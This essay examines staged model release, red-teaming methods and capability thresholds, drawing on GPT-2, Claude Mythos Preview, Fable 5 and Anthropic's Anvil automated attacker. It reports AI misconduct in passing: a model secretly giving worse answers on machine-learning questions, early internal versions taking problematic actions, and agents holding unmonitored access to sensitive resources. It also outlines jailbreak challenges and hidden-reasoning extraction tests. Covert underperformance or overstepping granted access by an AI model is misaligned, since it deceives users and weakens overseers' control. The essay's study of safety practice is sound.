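Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, group of users or permitted use, and learning from each step before taking the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, although no rule required it to. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a far more powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had a long written policy on dangerous models by then, but the policy did not require this decision. Labs wrote a good deal about gradual release between 2019 and 2026, and the two cases give some idea of how much of the original judgment they managed to write down.

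### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts were reasonable, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried its staff: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions and withheld the other three, along with the training data and code.

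OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build an equivalent model, but hoped that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss when such work should be published. It promised to return to the question in six months. GPT-2 had not failed any test, and OpenAI did not say what finding would persuade it to release the rest.

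OpenAI started calling the approach "staged release" in May, when it published the second model. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Models with more parameters generally write better.

| 2019 | Model released | What OpenAI published or shared with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; access to the two largest models for selected partners |
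| August | 774 million | A first report on the models' social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing and an updated report |

In May OpenAI also listed what it had weighed before taking the second step. It had considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much work a person still had to do, and how soon others would publish something similar. It had also looked at actual uses of the smaller model, asked experts to guess at uses nobody could observe, and considered the demand for beneficial uses. OpenAI gave these factors no weights, set no pass mark, and admitted it was still uncertain about some of them. Anyone could have copied the list into a policy, but a newcomer could not have used it to work out how to decide.

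Four outside groups studied the larger GPT-2 models between release stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the arrangements, which took extensive negotiation. A partner could use the model only for approved research and had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's text, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect GPT-2's text after the model had been trained further.

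The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. At Cornell, survey participants gave the 355-million-parameter model's text a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter model's 6.72 and the largest model's 6.91. When OpenAI released the largest model in November, it said the small increase between the last two scores had made it more inclined to do so. The 774-million-parameter model was already public by then, so OpenAI was considering how much harm the largest model would add. A comparison with the model released in February would have shown a larger difference. Staged release makes OpenAI's comparison natural because each release becomes the baseline for the next.

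OpenAI also watched public forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the talk. They found a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear sharing of malicious code. They noted that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and that several governments had experimented with the model.

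Meanwhile, others were reproducing GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version and intended to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that GPT-2 could be reproduced. OpenAI found it hard to learn how far such projects had progressed, because researchers tend to keep unpublished work private. Some other developers adopted OpenAI's caution. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, for example, released their news-writing model, GROVER, in stages.

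By November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2, so withholding the last version could no longer prevent anyone from getting the capability. OpenAI said it had nevertheless continued with its original plan, to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". This comes close to ossification, because the plan had largely lost its protective purpose, but OpenAI had found another purpose for it and said so openly. Solaiman and colleagues had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and did not think they had discovered a procedure others could simply follow. They wrote that the field urgently needed principled frameworks for such decisions.

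### The dispute over whether the caution was warranted

The first objections came within days. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the AI teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, presented a case for releasing the model because that side had received little careful thought. Its author did not claim to know the right answer. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. In the magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold it, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how their releases could be misused.

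Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had given a few news outlets access to a demo while withholding the full model from researchers, as Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. EFF's complaint was harder to dismiss than the suspicion about motives: outsiders had no way to check OpenAI's judgment, and OpenAI had not described a danger specific enough for them to test.

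The argument revived in March 2025, when OpenAI published its own account of the episode in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company explained that it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap, which it could prepare for only by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes another wording of the passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate". OpenAI now expected gradual progress and thought it could learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one.

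Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report who later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting history. He said the release of GPT-2 had been "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current philosophy, because the company had released the model in increments and shared what it learned each time. It had not needed to expect a sudden leap to do this. He was most worried by the burden of proof he saw in the new account. He thought it treated concerns as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and implied that without such evidence the company should "just keep shipping".

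Brundage was defending his own work, but the documents from 2019 support him. The company's February announcement was about spam, fake news and impersonation, which it presented as problems a text generator could soon cause. A belief in sudden leaps may have influenced some of the people involved, but the company did not give it as a reason.

The documents provide less evidence on whether the caution was necessary. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but it was monitoring public forums and, for most of the period, the effects of the smaller models. Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, looked back on it in an essay that compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it correctly. Willison (2024) discusses the essay in *GPT-2 five years later* and notes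 that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### From waiting to iterative deployment

Each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible, because people who had downloaded the weights could keep them. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its next models through an API, which let customers send requests to a model running on the company's own computers. OpenAI could see how customers used the model, restrict that use and cut off their access. It could therefore learn from a release in a way it could not with GPT-2, and it had less reason to wait before giving anyone access.

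A developer can control access to a model only as long as it keeps the weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to release a model, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first hosted the model itself in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. The survey treats staged release as one option among several and finds no standard length for a stage, though it estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

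Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued deployment guidance in June 2022, during this period of access by API. The guidance still called for monitoring how people use a model and adjusting their access, but it mainly covered how to run a service responsibly once customers were using it. It did not tell providers to withhold a model while they worked out what might go wrong, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in February 2019.

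The term broadened as the practice spread. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that for GPT-2 it had meant publishing a weaker version before the full one. For models behind an API, it could also mean starting with a few users or disabling certain functions at first. The author was sceptical that staged release mattered much while each new model was only slightly better than the last, particularly if a lab tested for dangerous abilities and monitored misuse well, but thought it would matter more once a small advance could make catastrophic misuse possible, or if labs turned out to be bad at testing and monitoring.

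OpenAI meanwhile made gradual release a general principle, which it calls "iterative deployment". Its 2025 account describes this as releasing systems, studying how people use them and applying the lessons to the next generation, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks become unacceptable relative to its benefits, OpenAI says it may instead test the model in a controlled setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model has produced rather than the model itself. The company also says it built revision into its Preparedness Framework "to avoid ossifying" as particular safety methods become obsolete.

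The practice of monitoring a release before widening access survived, and OpenAI made it more prominent than it had been in 2019. But uncertainty about a new kind of model, which was reason enough to withhold it in 2019, became mostly a reason to release it and learn from the results. Under iterative deployment, a lab that wants to withhold a model first needs to identify an unacceptable risk.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases that differ only slightly, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. He also thought the company was preparing justifications for departing from its earlier standards. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute objected that a gradual rollout may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. These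 objections matter little for a model like GPT-2 but a good deal for one that is much more capable than its predecessor.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Without human guidance, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This could help defenders repair flaws, but it could also help attackers break in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company decided against general release largely because of these abilities. Anthropic instead gave access to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

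The same document contains the assessment that the RSP required. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model, though with substantial uncertainty. It judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. It also judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any previous model. None of these conclusions ruled out a general release, and Anthropic states in a footnote that its decision against one "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

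In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz described Mythos as the first model since GPT-2 that its developer had initially kept from the public altogether. He thought the reasons were very different, because OpenAI had not known what GPT-2 could do, whereas Anthropic could describe what attackers would do with Mythos. He largely took Anthropic's word for this, since the company had publicly identified numerous bugs and persuaded major technology and security firms to take part, and a false claim would soon have embarrassed it. Anthropic had thus partly answered the complaint EFF made in 2019.

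He was alarmed that the RSP had not identified the danger. He had already criticised the February rewrite for leaving cyberattacks out of its main categories, and he found the omission stranger because Anthropic knew about Mythos when it published the new version. The third version of the RSP took effect on 24 February, the day the first early version of Mythos became available to staff. Anthropic may not have known everything by then, since it says that the early signs during training were of strong general abilities and that the cyber findings came from later testing. But Anthropic revised the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) three more times between the announcement and July, and the July version still has no threshold for cyberattacks, though it has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research.

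Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic also chose who received the model, as OpenAI had with its four research partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, had proposed giving this choice to a neutral "staged release board" instead. Such a board could give access to users a company might overlook, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering.

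### Review before internal use

For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test a model's alignment before making an early version of it, in this case Mythos, widely available to its own employees. A model that staff use for their daily work can reach the company's code and computers, so a misaligned one could do damage there before anyone outside the company has used it. Mythos passed, and staff began using it the same day the new RSP took effect.

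Mowshowitz thought this might be the most important decision in the process, because with a more capable model a mistake at this point could already be fatal. One day of testing can miss problems. Anthropic reports that it found problems in its own safety processes after using the model internally, and that early internal versions had taken some problematic actions. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas, the Anthropic employee who had defended the RSP rewrite, wrote that he wanted readers of the system card to come away worried about the state of safety processes in 2026, even more than about the model's behaviour.

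OpenAI encountered a similar problem through use. In July 2026 it described giving some of its staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time, then suspending access when the model failed in ways the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment. The staff turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. Such tests would have been hard to write in advance, which is the best argument for learning through use. But the method depends on early failures being small enough to recover from, and Anthropic's review was meant to guard against failures too serious for that.

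Anthropic did not write the review into the RSP. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to use the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable. Both duties can fall due after staff have started using the model. The sections on Risk Reports and governance do not require a test of 24 hours, or any other length, before staff use the model.

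The gap matters more when a company doesn't release its best model. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report revealing a model more capable than any it had released. Anthropic called it Model 2 and intended it only for internal use. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company described Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", the successor to Mythos Preview, but a smaller jump than Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic's report also covers an incident in which agents, models acting on their own, had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Six months after the first review, the RSP required Anthropic to account for its internal use of such models, but checking them beforehand was still a matter of habit.

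### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After April, Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview from a small group of partners to several hundred organisations concerned with infrastructure, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company opened this class of model to the public on 9 June. It did so by offering one model in two forms.

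The public form, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's behaviour to train a rival system. Anthropic removed some of these limits from the restricted form, Claude Mythos 5, which is available to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Tarre (2026) explains in *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits*. OpenAI had staged GPT-2 by size, so the public got a weaker model first. Anthropic gave the public the same underlying model as its partners and varied what each group could do with it. This approach is more precise, but it relies on safeguards that keep working while a great many people try to get round them.

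One of the limits was hidden. Fable 5 gave worse answers to some questions about machine learning research without telling the user, which the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called "shockingly hostile". *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic quickly changed this. The model now refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user in either case. Two months of restricted access had not prepared the company for this reaction. A narrow first stage reveals the problems that its users run into, and Anthropic's partners were using the model for cyber defence, so they could hardly have warned it about this one.

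### The policy as a minimum

Anthropic can answer Mowshowitz that a policy sets a minimum. It describes the RSP as only one part of its approach to safety and says that its commitments concerning competitors "do not preclude us from taking cautionary action" in other circumstances, including refusing to deploy a model. On this view, the Mythos decision went beyond the RSP's requirements without revealing a flaw in them, since a company that tried to list every reason for withholding a model would still miss some.

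That fairly describes what a policy can do, but it is less reassuring about what the RSP did. The RSP deals with the most severe harms, which Anthropic says include the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic might argue that even a wave of attacks on every major operating system would fall short of that. If that is right, the RSP's minimum excludes the only danger that has so far led the company to withhold a model from the public. Otherwise, the RSP should have covered that danger.

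The case gives some support to the view that written commitments force labs to act, though what the commitment produced was mostly paperwork. The RSP calls for a published analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, and the company produced one for Mythos even though few people could use it. The cyber tests that led Anthropic to limit access were outside the RSP's categories.

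This case gives mixed support to the fear that rules distort judgment. The staff who wrote the RSP had to guess which dangers would matter, and they missed one that appeared within weeks, much as OpenAI's experts had missed medical spam with GPT-3. Yet Anthropic kept looking after it got a favourable result under the RSP, so at least on this occasion, its staff did not treat compliance as the whole of safety.

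The critics who say that such policies never bound anyone have the simplest explanation. Anthropic could have released Mythos to everyone in April without breaking the RSP. Mowshowitz concluded that it all depends on trust, because a company inclined to act sensibly will do so without being told, and if it is not so inclined, "the RSP won't save you". He may be generalising too quickly, because Anthropic was choosing caution freely. Only a less welcome restriction could show whether a rule can restrain a company that wants to go ahead.

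## Red-teaming from expert improvisation to specified tests

A lab that releases a model in stages needs to find out beforehand what could go wrong at the next stage, and labs do much of this by red-teaming. The term comes from military exercises where some participants play the enemy, and computer security firms later used it for staged break-ins. AI labs began informally by inviting knowledgeable people, giving them an unreleased model and asking what worried them. By October 2026 Anthropic was scoring an automated attacker against paid human testers on a fixed set of questions. This made results much easier to compare but left out part of what the invited experts had been doing.

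### Invited experts and paid crowds

OpenAI asked outside experts to examine its image generator DALL-E 2 before releasing it in 2022. It chose them for their knowledge of particular fields. They considered harms ranging from bias and bullying to disinformation and trademarks. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in areas such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. In the system card, the document it published on the model's safety tests, OpenAI acknowledged that the experts tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted the risks, so a different group might have identified different ones.

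*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic instead recruited 324 workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn they chose the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They collected 38,961 attacks, and about 35% succeeded by the workers' own ratings.

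With so many attempts, the researchers could compare models of three sizes and with different safety measures. On an automatic harmlessness score, larger models trained on human feedback were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend. But the workers' ratings showed no clear effect of size for any kind of model.

The researchers had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the conversations to see how much people agreed on whether an attack had succeeded. They measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating. Ganguli and colleagues called this poor to fair agreement. The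 simpler scale increased agreement but recorded less detail, and anyone who writes down a definition of failure faces the same tradeoff.

Crowd testing also had limits. Some workers asked the models how to make bombs or drugs, and the researchers did not know whether they could tell a useful answer from nonsense. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. Anthropic staff, testing informally, found a successful kind of attack that was missing from the collection. Because Mechanical Turk pays by the task, some workers submitted near-identical attempts to complete more tasks.

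Ganguli and colleagues worked in isolation and would have liked help from others with questions such as who should red-team, what to tell the testers and what makes an attempt successful. Researchers were still studying the last question in November 2026, when the paper *What Counts as Attack Success?* appeared.

### Networks, bounties and policy clauses

In September 2023, OpenAI moved from inviting experts to keeping a standing pool of them, called the Red Teaming Network. Experts could apply to join, and the company would pick testers from the pool for particular projects. OpenAI paid the testers, required confidentiality and told applicants that the work might take as little as five to ten hours a year.

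*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that OpenAI had arrived at. Staff first identify the most important risks and choose testers accordingly. They then decide which model version, interface and instructions to give the testers, and ask them to record their findings in a structured form. Afterwards, staff turn what they can into automated tests for later models. Anthropic had a similar ambition. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which describes more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts in 2023, gives one aim as "a repeatable way" to do such testing across many topics.

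Bug bounties are more formal, because the company announces in advance what it will pay for. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* presents the company's programme as consistent with the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. In 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a later, invitation-only round. That round covered only universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, and only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The company's separate bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks and harmful content. Under its terms, Anthropic asks people to email such findings instead and keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith.

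Frontier safety frameworks could make deployment depend on the results of red-teaming. Anthropic's first RSP allowed the company to deploy a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards only if world-class experts had attacked it thoroughly and failed to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. The company expected this testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic.

American government guidance was looser. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, described four kinds of red team, made up of the general public, experts, a mix of both, or people working alongside AI systems. Its guidance did not define what result would count as too dangerous.

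### What a protocol has to settle

A written protocol has to specify who does the testing. In Anthropic's 2022 study, about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were far more effective than others. If a company repeats an exercise with different people, it can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the new testers are less skilled. The first RSP asked for experts who concentrated on the threat being tested, not students or people with general knowledge of the field. This makes exercises more alike, but it leaves less room for an unlikely outsider whom someone on the team might think to invite.

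Relying on expert judgment also leaves open which expert to ask. In 2024 Anthropic found that specialists reasonably disagreed about how new capabilities might cause harm, even for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* suggests one reason. In early 2025 the company's newest model beat human experts at planning the cloning of DNA but was worse than experts at some other tasks. A cloning specialist might therefore be alarmed by a model that a specialist in another field found unimpressive.

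The version under test matters because developers keep changing a model until it is released. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy itself and gather resources. It never had access to the version that OpenAI deployed, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. A protocol can name the version to be tested, but the lab must then stop improving the model during the test or accept results for a version it won't release. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic distinguishes large-scale human red-teaming of earlier filters from tests of the pre-release filters.

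A lab can also learn more by giving testers several versions of a model. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave American and British government testers models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed. Comparing the versions shows how much of a model's good behaviour comes from the safeguards.

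A failure to find anything means little without a record of the time and effort spent looking. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account of Anthropic's recent tests, reports that two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak that would get Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 to help with cyberattacks. Someone testing another model can compare their own effort with those figures. But a fixed allowance of hours makes it harder for experts to stop when the answers become repetitive, or to spend another week on something odd, as they can when working informally.

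Fixing the list of harms in advance has the most obvious drawback. If everyone works on the same eight questions about biological weapons, the company can compare testers, models and safeguards directly, but it will learn little about other harms. Ganguli and colleagues gave their workers few instructions in order to encourage creativity. They prepared 20 labels for the results, but reviewers often had to use "Other". While testing GPT-4o's speech in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice, a risk that probably wouldn't have been on anyone's list beforehand.

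Even a precise definition of failure leaves some decisions to judges. In early 2025 Anthropic ran a public challenge with HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties, on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new filters. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. The rules offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to pass them with a single universal jailbreak. Four teams passed all eight levels, and HackerOne describes one of their methods as "borderline-universal", a category not in the prize rules. Anthropic paid out $55,000, well above the two advertised prizes combined, so someone evidently used judgment in deciding the awards.

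A stricter definition of success ruled out most of the reported successes in a later test of safeguards against cyberattacks. According to 智东西, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported breaking through in 11. Anthropic disallowed nine of these because its definition required the protected model to carry out every step by itself. That rule is sensible for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker would not care where the rest of the help came from, and an expert asked only whether someone could do damage with the model might have counted all 11.

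A protocol must also specify who may publish. Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks for others to study, but they made that decision largely on their own, without shared norms to guide them. OpenAI's network works under confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic described the details of its biosecurity findings as highly sensitive. Such secrecy is often justified, but it may mean that only the company can make the comparisons a protocol allows. Testers also give up the freedom to warn the public when they think the company has misread their findings.

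In May 2024, Anthropic judged that question-and-answer tests were quick to run but might not reflect real risks, and that controlled trials with human subjects were informative but slow. It considered open-ended red-teaming by experts "less rigorous and reproducible" than these methods, but still valuable because it let people explore a model freely and made it easier to ask experts whether the other tests were relevant. A lab that stopped improvised red-teaming would therefore also lose a way to check its specified tests.

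### An automated attacker against the bounty hunters

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set the Roadmap goal of matching or outdoing its bug bounty by 1 January 2027. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) defines the test as a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's.

Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October and announced the result on 19 October. It compared its automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between 20 April and 11 September. The system and the human participants worked on the same eight questions against three generations of filters. For each of the 24 combinations of question and filter, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission. The system did better in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours,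 whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months.

The system, called Anvil, runs many separate copies of Claude that try to get past the safeguards and adjust to the responses they receive. 智东西 reports that in one bounty on these filters, testers put in 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three. Some of Anvil's 23 wins may therefore have been against human testers who had found very little. Anthropic also designed the comparison, ran it and judged the outcome. But the difference in speed is so large that a fairer contest would be unlikely to reverse it. Speed matters because a lab may have only hours or days to test its final safeguards before release, and bounty results that arrive two months later cannot influence the release decision.

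It is harder to say whether Anvil has kept the experts' skill. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and automated attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil had both used 30 of these, and Anvil scored higher on average in 21 of them. Anvil alone had used six, and people alone had used 18. The strategies that only people had used had a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil had used. But the score measures how well an attack worked against those particular filters, so the strategies Anvil missed may still succeed against future ones. Since people alone had used a third of the strategies, it seems worth continuing to ask them for attacks.

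The comparison also began after the most difficult part of the experts' work was over. Somebody had already decided that biological weapons were the danger, written the eight questions and defined a harmful answer. OpenAI had invited DALL-E 2's testers partly to make such decisions. The comparison didn't test whether Anvil could identify that Anthropic was asking the wrong questions. Automation appears to preserve, and even improve, the skill of attacking a chosen target, but nobody has yet published a comparable test of how well it chooses one.

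Automated test results can also be hard to compare. Anvil generally breaks through more often when a stronger Claude model powers it, so two results a year apart may reflect a better attacker as well as different safeguards. A lab can avoid this by replaying a fixed set of old attacks, but safeguards may then improve mainly against those. Anthropic used both methods on filters meant to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. On fixed attacks, the filters' miss rate fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real use, the success rate of extraction attempts fell to zero for Fable 5.1 but only from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5, a remaining weakness that the fixed test alone would not have shown.

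Professional bug hunters are having a similar argument. SecurityWeek quotes one of them, Khouani, who had used Claude in his work and concluded that AI is "a multiplier, not a replacement", and that success would go to people who knew what to look for and where. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos at almost the same time, and the magazine's article raised the question of whether AI would soon be more than a multiplier.

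### Whether red-teaming is display

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined industry exercises and the research literature. They found little consistency in the purpose of red-teaming, the system tested, the testers and their resources, or the decisions that followed. They allowed that companies might do useful red-teaming privately, but thought that offering such a vaguely defined activity as the answer to every AI risk came close to theatre. They listed questions for organisers to answer about scope, methods and what happens to the results.

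The 2023 White House commitments are open to this criticism because they included red-teaming but no particular response to its findings.

Practitioners tend to defend loosely specified red-teaming. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on their work at Microsoft to argue that red-teaming differs from safety benchmarking because a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team should also find new ones. They welcomed automation because it allows broader testing, but thought it could not replace human expertise, cultural knowledge and emotional intelligence. They also argued that nobody ever finishes securing an AI system, and that a realistic aim is to make attacks more expensive.

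This is a good answer to the demand for a fixed scope but a weaker one to the demand for consequences, because a team can explore freely and still know in advance who must act on its findings. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan, which it called non-binding, to update its filters regularly with data from the bug bounty and from internal and external red-teaming. Some evidence suggests that this kind of feedback loop works. As Anthropic improved the filters that protect Opus 5.5's hidden reasoning, the number of requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to extract a substantial amount of that reasoning rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

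Making attacks three times as expensive is a real gain, but it doesn't establish when a model is too easy to misuse to stay on the market. In the October comparison, Anvil found ways to get significantly harmful biological information past Anthropic's production filters within two days, and the company rightly counted this as a success for its red-teaming. The goal Anthropic had set in February measured the attacker's skill but didn't specify how much the attacker could find before the company had to restrict the model.

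## Whether capability thresholds can replace expert judgment

A red team can show how easily someone could misuse a model, but somebody still has to decide how much misuse is too much. Labs have tried to settle this in advance by setting capability thresholds, which staff could ideally apply just by running a test. In practice, they have often been unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research four times since introducing it in October 2024.

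### From a feared harm to a required safeguard

A threshold policy starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one of the most common, someone with ordinary scientific training uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. The company works out what the model would need to do for this to succeed and writes that down as the threshold. Staff then choose tests, such as exam questions on virology or a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The tests need good elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out everything the model can do, because a determined user may find abilities that a less thorough test would miss.

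Models also improve between tests, so the policy needs a safety margin. Anthropic's first RSP called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that a model that appeared safe in one test could not become dangerous before the next.

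A model that crosses a threshold needs particular safeguards. For the threshold on help with known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, a continual search for jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Someone must also decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make both decisions and then inform the board.

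An outsider can read most of this in a published policy. The hardest part to write down is how to judge from a test result whether a model has the ability the company is worried about, because no exam score means that a model could help a biology graduate make a weapon.

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain capability thresholds and nine contain conditions for halting deployment, but not the same nine. The South Korean company Naver has conditions for halting deployment but no thresholds, while Magic, which builds coding models, has thresholds but conditions only for halting development. In seven frameworks, the company promises to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests. Magic and xAI have thresholds but make no such promise, although they rely more on numerical benchmarks than most other companies do. Even an exact-looking benchmark score will be too low if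 the testers did not try hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities. Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative so it can apply them flexibly, whereas the European Union's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers.

The table compares the first version of each of the three best-known frameworks with a later one. Anthropic's July 2026 version was still current in December 2026. The later OpenAI and Google DeepMind versions are the ones METR compared in December 2025.

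| Framework | Dangers covered | How the company places a model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version, 2023 | Catastrophic misuse; models that copy themselves and act independently | Tests specified in advance, with a sixfold margin | ASL-3 safeguards, or a pause until they are ready |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems; automated research | An argument from all the evidence | Measures the company plans for itself; stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
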